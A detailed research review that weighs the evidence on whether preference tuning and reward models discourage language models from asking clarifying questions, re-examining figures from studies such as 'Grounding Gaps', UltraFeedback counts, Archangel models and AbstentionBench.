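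This result is compatible with a bias against questions in preference training, for two reasons. First, the judges compared completed exchanges. Lee and colleagues described a clarifying question that led to a fitting answer, but a rater comparing next replies doesn't know whether the question will lead to one. Second, the alternative to the question was a list of three or four answers, which is less appealing than a single answer because the user has to read several to find the right one. In preference training, a clarifying question is mostly compared with one short, confident answer, because chatbots usually guess.

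The test also assumed that everything after the clarifying question would go well. Real systems of the time were much less reliable. Lee and colleagues' best system scored only 40.5 out of 100 on F1 when answering ambiguous questions with the clarification included. Judges who had seen actual output might have liked the clarifying questions less.

More recently, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, recruited 180 people to plan everyday decisions with an assistant, such as renting an apartment or buying earbuds. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it gave a plan of about 200 words. For the rest, it gave a plan at once. Each person saw three plans, two of which broke a requirement written in the task description. For example, one plan allowed two weeks for delivery of a smart lock that had to be installed within a week.

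| | Plan given at once | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average confidence in using the plan (0–100) | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Average time spent reviewing a plan | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |

People who answered questions first also reported more satisfaction and a stronger sense that the assistant had understood them. Better plans could explain part of this, because the assistant followed the preferences people gave in their answers but chose between the options at random when it asked nothing. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of being asked and getting a plan that fits.

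The faulty plans show a drawback of judging by satisfaction. Among people who had answered the assistant's questions, 60% accepted a plan with a fault in a topic it had asked about, and 43% accepted one with a fault elsewhere. They pointed out the first kind of fault in 23% of cases and the second in 37%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering clarifying questions makes people feel understood and less inclined to check. If so, ratings of whole exchanges could reward questions for making people feel understood, even when the final answer is wrong.

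The way researchers ask people to judge replies can also change which reply they choose. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students compare pairs of replies from Anthropic's data and, on another occasion, score the same replies one at a time. The scores implied the same choice (first reply, second reply or neither) in 60% of cases, about as often as two different students agreed when using the same format. No student repeated the same task, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. Even so, the result suggests that Lee and colleagues' judges might have chosen differently from raters who see only the next reply.

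### Reward models and uncertain language

The second claim in the hypothesis is that reward models learn to score clarifying questions lower. The closest evidence is about hedging with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but maybe". Hedging and asking both express doubt, but a hedged response still gives an answer.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested an OpenAssistant reward model with questions about capital cities and 30 common ways to begin an answer. Plain statements scored highest, averaging 4.03, followed by confident phrases such as "I'm certain it's" at 0.82 and hedges at −1.86. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, a rater would choose an average plain statement over an average hedge about 99.7% of the time and over an average confident phrase about 96% of the time.

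The human labels behind this reward model show a much smaller bias. Zhou and colleagues examined four datasets used to train it, including Anthropic's. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the replies that raters preferred and 5.02% of those they rejected. If the two groups are the same size, raters preferred about 47% of the replies that contained a hedge. Raters didn't favor confident phrases either. These appeared in 2.72% of preferred replies and 2.95% of rejected ones.

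The two measurements differ too much to show that the reward model turned a slight human dislike of hedging into an extreme one. A hedge in a real reply may be a few words in a long text, whereas Zhou and colleagues describe giving the reward model only the opening phrase, such as "I think it's". What the hedge is about also matters. A rater could reasonably dislike a hedge about a fact that is easy to look up, such as the capital of Mauritania, but doubt about what the user wants is justified when a request is ambiguous.

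Zhou and colleagues also compared models from different stages of training. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, base models hedged more often than they used confident phrases, and models trained with RLHF did the reverse. This is consistent with the low reward scores for hedges.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison between reward models and people, though on different features of replies. The researchers used a language model to rewrite replies to be longer, more like a list, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. People, four reward models and three AI judges then chose between the two versions. Averaged over the five features, the reward models and judges disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of comparisons. On technical language and vagueness, the reward models disagreed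 with people more than half the time.

These rewritten pairs provide better evidence that a reward model can exaggerate patterns in its training data. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was slightly negative for people (−0.12) but positive for a reward model (+0.36). Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of this to small imbalances in the training labels. For instance, when only one of two replies contained technical language, raters had chosen that reply 54.4% of the time. If raters chose direct answers over clarifying questions slightly more often than not, a reward model might exaggerate that preference too.

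Two of the five features could also put clarifying questions at a disadvantage. The models chose the longer version of a reply in about 60% of comparisons, and a clarifying question is usually much shorter than an answer. They also favored vague replies that touch on many points over specific replies. The models might therefore prefer an answer that briefly addresses every reading of a request over a short, precise question, but the study included no clarifying questions.

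He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, looked for such preferences without a preset list. They trained a language model to propose reasons why one reply scored higher than another. To test a reason, they added the relevant feature to the lower-scoring reply, removed it from the higher-scoring one, and checked whether the scores changed as predicted.

A reward model called RM-Mistral-7B reportedly tends to prefer replies that answer the request "plainly and upfront" with little extra commentary. This pattern bears more directly on the hypothesis than anything about hedging, because a clarifying question postpones the answer. But the same reward model also seemed to favor friendly, engaged conversation, which might raise the score of a clarifying question. Both patterns are tentative, since at most about 45% of the proposed reasons for this reward model passed the check in both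 directions.

He and colleagues also found that RM-Mistral-7B tended to favor assertive wording, such as "You should expect around 70% accuracy" in place of "You can expect". But it also tended to favor precise statements of uncertainty, such as a claim of "roughly 80–90% confidence". This complicates the result on hedging, because a reward model may penalize "I'm not sure" but reward doubt that sounds expert. It is hard to predict how such a model would score a clarifying question like "Do you mean soccer or American football?"

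### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have asked people or AI judges to choose between a direct answer and a clarifying question as the next reply to an ambiguous request. The first claim in the hypothesis therefore lacks a direct test, though researchers often treat it as established. Counting questions in a preference dataset such as UltraFeedback gives less direct evidence, because the preferred and rejected replies differ in many other ways.

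Researchers could easily test whether raters prefer answers to clarifying questions because they miss the ambiguity. They could tell only some raters which reading the user intended, and point out the ambiguity to half of each group. If raters preferred the answer only when they hadn't noticed the ambiguity, clearer instructions might solve the problem. If they preferred it even when they knew the request was ambiguous, they might think guessing serves the user better. The researchers would need to vary the quality of the guesses, since it is reasonable to prefer a correct guess, and their length, to separate a dislike of questions from a dislike of short replies.

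### The case for answering first

Raters who prefer a direct answer may sometimes be right. A clarifying question costs every user some time, while a wrong guess costs time only to those who meant something else, and they can usually correct it in their next message. Let p be the chance that the guess is right, c the cost of answering the question and d the cost of noticing and correcting a wrong guess. Asking is then worthwhile when:

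c < (1 − p) × d

The cost c depends on the form of the question. In *ProCompNav* (2026), a study of systems that navigate to a particular object after an ambiguous request, 20 people took a median of 9.25 seconds to answer an open question and 2.69 seconds to answer one with only two possible answers. All 20 preferred the second type. The table uses these times to calculate how much time a wrong guess must waste for asking to save time on average.

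| Chance that the guess is right | Two-option question | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 seconds | 19 seconds |
| 80% | 13 seconds | 46 seconds |
| 95% | 54 seconds | 185 seconds |

When a guess is right 95% of the time, even a quick question is worthwhile only if a mistake would waste almost a minute. Many chat requests probably fall below that threshold. The true thresholds are somewhat higher, because the user must also wait for the question and read it. In the same study, 14 of the 20 participants preferred getting several questions at once to getting them one at a time, which suggests that interruptions bother users apart from the time they take.

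Users may also ignore questions when they already have results to look at. *MIMICS* (Zamani, Quispe and colleagues, 2020) collected 414,362 queries for which Bing had displayed a clarification box above its results. Each box had appeared at least ten times, but only 71,188 (17%) had received any clicks. Most boxes said "select one to refine your search", and those that instead asked which thing the user meant drew even less engagement on average.

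This is weak evidence about how often people want clarification. Bing showed its results at the same time, so a user who found the right page had no reason to click on the box. Zamani and colleagues also warn that their sample does not represent click rates on Bing as a whole. In a second sample, selected differently, users clicked on 53% of the boxes. Chatbots can still copy the compromise in this design by giving the most likely answer and then asking whether the user meant something else, so only those who need the question have to respond. Anthropic's prompt for Claude recommends roughly this approach.

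The argument for answering first depends on users noticing when the model has guessed their meaning wrong, which is difficult if the model doesn't say what it assumed. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 people saw the beginning of an AI system's answer to a hard trivia question and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on plain statements almost 90% of the time, about as often as on openly confident ones. When the answer began with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. Someone who asks about football and gets the name of a soccer player will spot the mistake, but someone who gets a figure for the wrong year can't tell from the figure alone. Stating the assumed year would make the mistake visible and add only a few words.

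## An experiment that followed questions through preference training

The hypothesis's third claim is that preference tuning makes a model ask fewer questions than it did before. Testing this requires comparing the same model at several points in its training. *Grounding or Guesswork?* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison using conversations in which people often check what the other person means. The paper, which appeared at a conference in June 2024 as *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, is the best-known evidence that preference tuning discourages clarifying questions.

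Its figures support the narrower claim that, as preference tuning went on, one model's clarifying questions matched less and less well with the moments when a person would ask one. The number of clarifying questions did not clearly fall.

### Putting a model in the expert's place

Linguists call the knowledge and assumptions that two speakers share "common ground." People build it with small conversational moves, which Shaikh and colleagues call grounding acts. They counted three kinds. The first is the clarifying question, as when a student in an English lesson describes being the leader of her class, like a president or mayor, and the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" The second is the follow-up question, as when someone is sad that their friends resent them for changing jobs, and a supporter asks whether they are happy about the new position. The third is the acknowledgment, a message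 such as "I see" that only signals understanding.

Putting "O.K." in front of a question helps distinguish follow-up questions from clarifying ones. If it sounds natural, the question is probably a follow-up, because the speaker has already understood. "O.K. Are you happy about the new position?" sounds natural, but "O.K. Do you mean soccer or American football?" sounds odd, so the second is probably a clarifying question.

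The conversations came from three public collections: one of teachers giving English lessons in a chatroom, one of crowdworkers giving emotional support to someone with a problem, and one of crowdworkers trying to persuade someone to donate to a charity. Shaikh and colleagues sampled 100 conversations from each collection and cut the lessons to 92 messages, the emotional support conversations to 22 and the persuasion conversations to 20.

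At each point where the expert (the teacher, supporter or persuader) had written a message, a model received the real conversation so far and an instruction such as "Roleplay a therapist", then wrote its own version of that message. The model's versions were never added to the conversation, so each expert message can be compared with one that a model wrote from the same history. The later study of chat logs by Shaikh and colleagues does not allow this comparison.

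GPT-4 then labeled each message with at most one kind of act. It often confused clarifying questions with follow-ups when its prompt contained no examples. With examples, its F1 score for clarifying questions ranged from 0.75 to 1.00 across collections, but the test messages contained only 32 clarifying questions in total.

### How often people and GPT-3.5 clarified

The first comparison used GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The table shows the share of messages that contained each act.

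| Act | Support: people | Support: GPT-3.5 | Lessons: people | Lessons: GPT-3.5 | Persuasion: people | Persuasion: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 3.05% | 0% | 3.77% | 0.57% | 0.28% | 0% |
| Follow-up question | 27.87% | 10.78% | 12.04% | 11.56% | 8.18% | 1.66% |
| Acknowledgment | 12.9% | 1.05% | 16.59% | 5.68% | 6.11% | 1.8% |

Even people rarely asked clarifying questions, doing so in about one message in 33 when giving emotional support and one in 27 when teaching. GPT-3.5 asked none in the emotional-support conversations. The persuasion data cannot show a gap in clarification because the human persuaders hardly ever asked what the other person meant.

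The paper's headline figure, that models are 77.5% less likely than people to use grounding acts, combines all three acts, so it does not measure asking alone. The counting rules also make the gap in acknowledgments look larger. A message counts as an acknowledgment only if it contains nothing else, so when GPT-3.5 writes "I can understand why that would make you feel down" and then gives advice, the acknowledgment is not counted.

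Shaikh and colleagues also read 160 cases in which a person had used a grounding act and the model had not. Two annotators agreed on the type of omission in 132 of them (82.5%). Of these, 44% were missing acknowledgments, 39% were missing follow-up questions and 17% were missing clarifying questions.

Only about ten of the 132 cases involved a specific ambiguity. In one, a student wrote that one-to-one classes are sometimes abbreviated as "121", and the teacher asked whether the student meant that "121" is not formal. The model assumed so and explained when to use the abbreviation. In the other twelve or so missing clarifications, the person was checking their understanding. For instance, a supporter repeated back that someone's partner had cheated and the couple had broken up, then asked if that was right. Such checks can prevent misunderstandings, but they differ from asking which of two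 things an ambiguous request means.

Comparing three OpenAI models gave Shaikh and colleagues a reason to suspect that training was reducing questions. In emotional support conversations, GPT-3.5 Instruct, trained with an older procedure, asked follow-up questions in 29.35% of its messages, compared with 10.76% for the chat version of GPT-3.5 and 12.26% for GPT-4. Clarifying questions had little room to fall, since they were almost absent from all three models, at 0.12%, 0% and 0.35% respectively.

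### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

A model could ask as often as a person and still ask at the wrong times. Shaikh and colleagues therefore also measured whether models and people used each act at the same points, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of points at which the two agree, and p_e is the share at which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the act. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

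Suppose a conversation log has 1,000 points where a clarifying question is possible. A person asks at 30 of them and a model asks at 30, but only ten of those points are the same. The two agree at those ten points and at the 950 where neither asks, so p_o is 96%. By chance, both would ask at 0.03 × 0.03 of the points and neither would ask at 0.97 × 0.97, so p_e is 94.2% and κ is about 0.31.

A model that never asks would agree with this person at 970 points, or 97%. Its raw agreement is higher, but its κ is 0 because it would match the person that often by chance. A model that asks at every point also has a κ of 0, so neither fixed habit raises the score.

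To measure how well people agree with one another, Shaikh and colleagues had therapists and counselors write the next message in 50 of the emotional-support conversations, with two people working separately on each. Their κ was 0.48 for clarifying questions, 0.36 for follow-ups and 0.29 for acknowledgments. The first figure is very uncertain because the test included only four clarifying questions. The moderate values also show that a low κ isn't necessarily a failure, since two professionals can reasonably ask at different moments.

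### Training Mistral 7B

OpenAI's models differ in many undisclosed ways, so Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model themselves. They followed the recipe in *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) for turning the base model Mistral 7B into a chatbot.

The first stage was SFT on about 200,000 conversations from UltraChat, a dataset written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The second was DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of replies rated by GPT-4. Shaikh and colleagues trained for three passes over the data in each stage, saved ten evenly spaced checkpoints per stage, and had every checkpoint rewrite the supporters' messages. The DPO stage started from the SFT checkpoint that agreed best with people.

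Agreement with people (κ) showed no trend during SFT but declined during DPO for all three acts. The correlation between training steps and κ was −0.78 for clarifying questions, −0.70 for follow-ups and −0.89 for acknowledgments, all statistically significant. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfectly straight decline, but the correlation doesn't measure how large the decline was.

Readers often take the −0.78 to mean that DPO made the model ask fewer clarifying questions. The rates themselves are in a separate table in the paper, summarized here with their margins of error:

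| | People | Mistral after SFT | Mistral after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 3.05% ± 1.2 | 0.47% ± 0.5 | 0.93% ± 0.8 |
| Follow-up questions | 27.87% ± 4.4 | 20.03% ± 3.1 | 15.99% ± 2.7 |
| Acknowledgments | 12.89% ± 3.7 | 12.08% ± 3.4 | 19.11% ± 4.1 |
| κ, clarifying questions | | 0.12 ± 0.16 | 0.10 ± 0.13 |
| κ, follow-up questions | | 0.18 ± 0.08 | 0.15 ± 0.08 |
| κ, acknowledgments | | 0.27 ± 0.10 | 0.19 ± 0.08 |

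Clarifying questions were twice as common after DPO, but the error margins overlap too much for this to be evidence of a real increase. Follow-up questions became about a fifth less common, and acknowledgments became more than 50% more common. According to the paper's abstract, RLHF leads to less grounding, but overall this model used grounding acts in 36% of its messages after DPO, compared with 33% before.

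The clarification figures depend on very few messages. The smallest rates in the emotional-support results are close to multiples of 0.117%, which is consistent with about 860 messages per model. If that is right, people asked 26 clarifying questions, the SFT model about four and the DPO model about eight. The reported values of κ are consistent with each model asking at the same moment as the human supporter twice. The DPO model's κ would then be lower because it asked about four more questions at other moments. One more match would have raised κ by about 0.06, more than twice the difference between the two models.

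The decline over the ten DPO checkpoints is stronger evidence than this before-and-after difference, but it also has weaknesses. All ten checkpoints come from one training run, and neighboring ones resemble each other, so they are not ten independent tests. The choice of starting point could also cause a decline. DPO started from the best of ten SFT checkpoints, which probably scored well partly by luck on these particular conversations, and further training of any kind would tend to reduce that advantage. Repeating the run from several starting points and measuring on fresh conversations would show how much of the trend comes from DPO.

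Preferences had already influenced Mistral indirectly before DPO. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which wrote the UltraChat conversations, had itself gone through RLHF, and it never asked a clarifying question in the emotional-support test. Mistral could have picked up the same habit by imitating those conversations during SFT. Only 11.83% of the SFT samples contained any question from the assistant. Before DPO began, Mistral asked clarifying questions in just 0.47% of its messages, so whatever made it ask so much less often than people had already taken effect.

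### Llama models trained on human preferences

The falls in frequency that people quote from the paper come from another set of models, called Archangel. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, trained these to compare methods of preference tuning. Their data combined Anthropic's comparisons with OpenAssistant and SHP, two other collections of human preferences. Archangel is therefore closer than UltraFeedback to the original conjecture, which concerns human raters. Shaikh and colleagues tested the versions based on Llama 7B, again with emotional-support conversations:

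| Llama 7B | Clarifying questions | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgments | κ, clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.01% | 15.59% | 15.28% | 0.14 |
| After SFT | 2.24% | 15.21% | 16.73% | 0.14 |
| After SFT and DPO | 2.11% | 11.21% | 16.11% | 0.05 |
| After SFT and PPO | 2.58% | 12.12% | 14.05% | 0.07 |

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the algorithm developers traditionally use in the last step of RLHF. Shaikh and colleagues report that, compared with SFT alone, grounding acts became 7.0% less frequent with PPO and 12.1% less frequent with DPO. These are relative changes averaged over the three acts.

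Clarifying questions changed differently from the averages. With PPO, follow-up questions fell by 20% and acknowledgments by 16%, but clarifying questions rose by 15%. With DPO, follow-up questions fell by 26%, acknowledgments by 4% and clarifying questions by 6%. If each model again wrote about 860 messages, that 6% drop is a single clarifying question. The largest fall in clarifying questions came earlier, between the base model and SFT, and was only about seven messages.

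Agreement with people did fall clearly. The κ for clarifying questions dropped from 0.14 after SFT to 0.05 with DPO and 0.07 with PPO. This fits the Mistral result, even though the base model and preference data were different. But there were very few matches with human supporters, perhaps four after SFT and two after either kind of preference tuning.

The PPO result is also a poor test of ordinary RLHF. Ethayarajh and colleagues used a simplified version that learned from a fixed set of replies, with a reward of +1 for each preferred reply and −1 for each rejected one. It had no reward model and did not score new text generated by the model during training. They acknowledge that calling it PPO is "somewhat imprecise". They also found that, for models of up to 7 billion parameters, preference tuning barely improved reply quality over SFT alone, as judged by GPT-4. A small effect on clarification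 in a model of this size does not rule out a larger one in commercial chatbots.

All four Llama models asked clarifying questions in 2% to 3% of their messages, close to the 3.05% for people, so they show little of the gap in frequency that the study set out to explain. The SFT data may be part of the reason. Llama imitated replies that people had preferred, while Mistral imitated conversations written entirely by GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, the base models also differ, and nobody measured how often Mistral asked clarifying questions before SFT.

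### Questions in the preference data

Shaikh and colleagues also looked for a cause in the data used for DPO. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built *UltraFeedback* by collecting 63,967 prompts and drawing four replies to each from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For Zephyr, Tunstall and colleagues took the reply with the highest average score as the preferred one and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one.

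These single-turn labels come from GPT-4, which seems likely to mark down short replies. When a user asked about the best time to take vitamin D supplements, GPT-4 gave a 3 for instruction-following to a two-sentence answer because it lacked detail, and a 5 to a long answer with four numbered guidelines. A clarifying question would contain even less detail than the two-sentence answer.

Shaikh and colleagues found at least one question in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. With about 62,000 pairs, a difference this large is almost certainly not due to chance. They conclude that preference datasets "explicitly signal that asking questions is dispreferred". They suggest that people who judge a single step can easily agree on whether a reply is accurate, relevant and clear, which would favor replies that address the prompt immediately. But the count covers only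 one dataset, in which GPT-4 judged the replies.

The count also includes every kind of question, such as closing offers of more help, rhetorical questions in essays and quiz items, and clarifying questions may be a small minority. Most of the prompts were not chosen for ambiguity. They came from sources such as trivia tests, collections of standard language tasks and people's chats with ChatGPT. When a request is clear, GPT-4 would be right to mark down a response that asks what it means.

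The count also doesn't show that GPT-4 objected to the questions themselves. Weaker models may ask more questions, which would make questions more common in rejected replies even if GPT-4 ignored them. Cui and colleagues tried to limit such links between style and quality by including models of several sizes from the same family, but this cannot remove all of them.

### How strongly training could amplify the difference

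Since preference training can amplify a mild preference, even the difference between 13.77% and 18.35% could in theory matter a great deal. To estimate the effect, assume first that the two replies in a pair are independent, so that a question in one makes a question in the other neither more nor less likely. The pairs in which only one reply contains a question then divide as follows:

- Only the preferred reply has one: 0.1377 × (1 − 0.1835) = 11.2% of all pairs
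- Only the rejected reply has one: 0.1835 × (1 − 0.1377) = 15.8% of all pairs

A reply with a question therefore beats one without in 11.2 of every 27 such pairs, or about 41.5%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that win rate corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.415 / 0.585), or about −0.34.

Tunstall and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for Zephyr. At that value, ideal training multiplies the odds of a question by exp(−0.34 / 0.1), which is about 1/30. A model that starts out asking 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9. Training lowers them to about 1 to 275, so the model asks roughly 0.4% of the time.

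Ethayarajh and colleagues prove an equivalent formula for DPO. If a share p of conflicting labels favors one of two replies, ideal training multiplies the odds of that reply by (p / (1 − p))^(1/β). With p at 0.415 and β at 0.1, the multiplier is again about 1/30.

Several assumptions in this example are doubtful. Replies to the same prompt probably aren't independent, since some prompts invite questions more than others. If questions tend to appear in both replies or neither, fewer pairs differ, so replies with questions must lose a larger share of those pairs to produce the same gap of 4.58 percentage points between rejected and preferred replies. For example, if only 20% of pairs differed, a reply with a question would win 38.6% of them, and the asking rate would fall from 10% to about 0.1%.

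The other assumptions mostly make the example underestimate how many questions remain after training. It assumes that a reply lost because of its question, when an error might have been the reason. It applies the same penalty to clarifying questions, closing offers and quiz items, whether the request is ambiguous or clear. It also assumes that training reaches its ideal end point.

The measured rates differ greatly from the formula's ideal ones. After SFT, Mistral asked a follow-up or clarifying question in 20.5% of its emotional-support messages. The formula predicts that DPO would reduce this to about 0.8%, but the measured rate was 16.9%. For clarifying questions alone, it predicts a fall from 0.47% to about 0.015%, but the rate rose to 0.93%. The fall in the combined rate is about what the formula would give with a β of 1.4, an unusually strong restraint on training.

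The comparison is loose, because Shaikh and colleagues do not report their value of β, and emotional support differs from most UltraFeedback prompts. Other differences between the replies may also have predicted GPT-4's ratings better than questions did. If rejected replies were usually less accurate or less detailed, the model could learn to avoid those faults and still ask most of its questions. The amplification is mathematically possible, but in this experiment it did not approach the scale that the simple calculation suggests.

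### A prompt that asked for more questions

Finally, Shaikh and colleagues tried to correct GPT-3.5 with a prompt. They instructed the model to ask clarifying questions to check its understanding or resolve an ambiguity, to use follow-up questions, and to acknowledge what the person had written. They also told it to use these strategies carefully, like a trained therapist, and not to overuse them.

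| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 3.05% | 0% | 1.16% |
| Follow-up questions | 27.87% | 10.76% | 42.32% |
| Acknowledgments | 12.89% | 1.05% | 2.54% |
| κ, clarifying questions | | 0 | −0.02 |
| κ, follow-up questions | | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Despite the warning, follow-up questions became almost four times as common, reaching about one and a half times the human rate. Clarifying questions rose from none to 1.16% of messages, but their κ was slightly below zero. Shaikh and colleagues say the timing of these questions was significantly worse than chance and conclude that prompting alone is unlikely to close the gap with people.

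The evidence about clarification is too limited to support "worse than chance". A rate of 1.16% across 860 messages is about ten questions, and the reported κ is consistent with all ten missing the 26 points where people had clarified. Ten questions placed at random would miss all 26 points about three times in four. The margin of error makes the result look more certain than it is, because Shaikh and colleagues calculated it by resampling the data, and resampling cannot produce a match if the original data contain none.

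The timing of follow-up questions did improve, with κ more than doubling to 0.26, compared with 0.36 between two human professionals. GPT-3.5 could therefore respond to the conversation when choosing where to ask for more information. The prompt also got it to ask a few clarifying questions, but there is no sign that it asked them where people had needed to.

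## Other model families before and after tuning

In the Mistral and Archangel models, clarifying questions did not clearly become rarer during preference tuning, but those models are small. *How Do LLMs Ask Questions?*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper by Jung, Mun and colleagues, compared three larger models from other developers (OLMo-2-13B, Qwen-3-30B and Llama-4-Maverick) at different stages of training. The base versions of OLMo and Qwen asked more questions seeking information or confirmation than their tuned versions did, but the tuned version of Llama 4 asked more than its base version.

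### Questions in replies to Reddit posts

The models replied to 3,564 posts from r/NoStupidQuestions, a Reddit forum for everyday questions. Half of the posts had drawn questions from several commenters, and the other half had drawn none. The researchers did not choose posts for ambiguity. In one typical post, the poster asks why some people eat straight from the container.

OpenAI's o3 model extracted the questions from each reply and sorted them by type, using a scheme that the linguists Stivers and Enfield developed for human conversation. None of the types exactly matches a clarifying question, as this table shows. The last column is an interpretation added to the scheme.

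| Type | Example | Could it be a clarifying question? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | "Are you busy tonight?" | Yes, if it asks for a missing detail |
| Request for confirmation | "So you're coming tomorrow night." | Yes, if it checks a reading of the request |
| Repair | "He went where?" | Yes |
| Suggestion, offer or request | "Did you want some?" | Rarely |
| Assessment | "Isn't it beautiful out today?" | No |
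| Rhetorical question | "Everything comes out in the wash, doesn't it?" | No |
| Thinking out loud | "Now where are my keys?" | No |

The last category, "other", covers challenges and anything else. On 136 questions, o3's labels agreed well with human labels (kappa of 0.78). But the sample had only four questions from each of 29 model and prompt combinations, plus 20 written by people. That is too few to show how accurate the labels are for any one model or for rare types such as repair.

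The differences between training stages varied by family:

| Type of question | OLMo-2-13B | Qwen-3-30B | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking information or confirmation | Base asks more | Base asks more | Tuned asks more |
| Suggestion, offer or request | Base asks more | Tuned asks more | Tuned asks more |
| Rhetorical | No significant difference | Tuned asks more | Tuned asks more |

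Jung and colleagues' counting method could explain part of Qwen's result. Each question in a reply with n questions counts as 1/n, so a reply with one request for information scores 1 for that type, but only a third if it also contains two rhetorical questions. Qwen's tuned version asked more rhetorical questions, which alone could make its requests for information seem to fall. The method is less likely to explain OLMo's result, because rhetorical questions didn't change significantly and offers became rarer. It can't explain Llama's increase, because every type in the table rose.

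In OLMo, at least part of the drop came before any preference tuning, since the base model asked more questions seeking information or confirmation than the SFT checkpoint did. The researchers also tested the final Instruct version, which had been trained with both DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. Because the researchers did not test the checkpoint between SFT and Instruct, any difference between those two versions could come from either DPO or RLVR.

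### Closing offers

On Reddit, people's requests for information were usually short and stood alone, sometimes just "why". The models tended to put theirs inside or at the end of a long answer, often in stock forms such as "Would you like to know more about…?" or "What do you think?" Jung and colleagues describe these closing questions as requests for information, a type that would also include questions about a missing detail. Llama's increase in these requests could therefore be mostly closing offers.

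Their sample replies to the post about eating from the container illustrate the problem. OLMo's Instruct version listed six reasons, added a warning about washing containers, and ended with "Would you like to delve further into any aspect of this topic?" DeepSeek-R1 gave an even longer answer, then asked which food or situation the user had in mind. That question could have changed the answer, but the model had already given one. The prompt for these samples told the models to "feel free to ask any questions if necessary". With this prompt, requests for information exceeded the human level by as much as 85.1 percentage points, so a model can ask often and still answer first.

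Closing questions are also common in ordinary use. Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Question Curious?*, sorted questions from four collections of conversations. In WildChat, offers to continue, such as "Would you like me to continue?", were among the largest groups, along with requests for context. Their scheme labels these two groups separately from each other and from questions about ambiguity and format. It would suit a comparison of training stages better than the scheme for human conversation, because researchers could leave out the offers.

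Models seem to acquire their own stock endings during SFT. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared two openly released families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of tuning. Differences in how the two families ended their replies became pronounced during SFT and were larger still after RLVR. In a separate comparison of five families (Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite), differences in stock endings grew by 169% between the 2024 and 2026 releases. These figures measure how much models differ from one another, not how often they make offers, so the size of any increase in closing offers remains unknown. If each developer's models end replies in their own way, the total number of questions could rise in one family and fall in another even if both asked for clarification as often as before.

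### Why base models are a poor baseline

How often a base model asks questions depends heavily on the kind of text its prompt resembles. One of the four prompts in Jung and colleagues' study contained only the title and body of a Reddit post. Such text is most likely to be followed by a Reddit comment, and on half of these posts several commenters had asked questions. A base model could therefore ask often simply because it predicts Reddit well. Reddit commenters also have less reason than a chatbot to answer at once, since one person can ask "why?" and leave others to answer the post.

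Other prompts can lead a base model to imitate a chatbot instead. The sample reply from OLMo's base version begins with "Assistant:", lists four reasons, and ends with a question about whether any of them "resonate with you". Its training data probably included chatbot conversations. The closing question looks just like those of the tuned models, so the habit of ending with a question did not come entirely from tuning.

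Giving the base and tuned versions the same prompt does not necessarily make them comparable. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that a small Qwen3 base model produced gibberish when prompted in chat format. The researchers had to use plain text for the base model and chat format for the tuned one, which mixed the effect of tuning with that of the prompt. Qiu and colleagues treated their base models only as a reference point because they had given them three example replies to imitate. Comparisons between SFT and later checkpoints avoid this difficulty because all of these checkpoints can use the same chat format.

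### Declining to answer is a different measure

The most detailed results by training stage concern abstention, which includes much more than asking clarifying questions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets in which some questions have no definite answer. Some of these questions concern unsolved problems or rest on false premises, and others leave out necessary information. For example, one question asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight.

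The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained. Llama 3.1 8B judged the replies, with 88% accuracy against human labels. It was instructed to count a reply as abstention if the tested model asked for clarification, said that it did not know, or pointed out the ambiguity and answered every reading. An answer with enough caveats could also count. Of the five kinds of reply to an ambiguous request, only the silent guess clearly does not count as abstention.

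Abstention recall counts both clarifying questions and refusals, so it doesn't measure how often a model asks. A model that asks for clarification on 30% of unclear questions and refuses 10% would have the same recall, 40%, as one that asks on 5% and refuses 35%. GPT-4o averaged 69% recall on AbstentionBench but asked for clarification on only 0.5% of the ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's test. The two tests used different questions, but the size of the gap is a strong reason not to treat the measures as equivalent.

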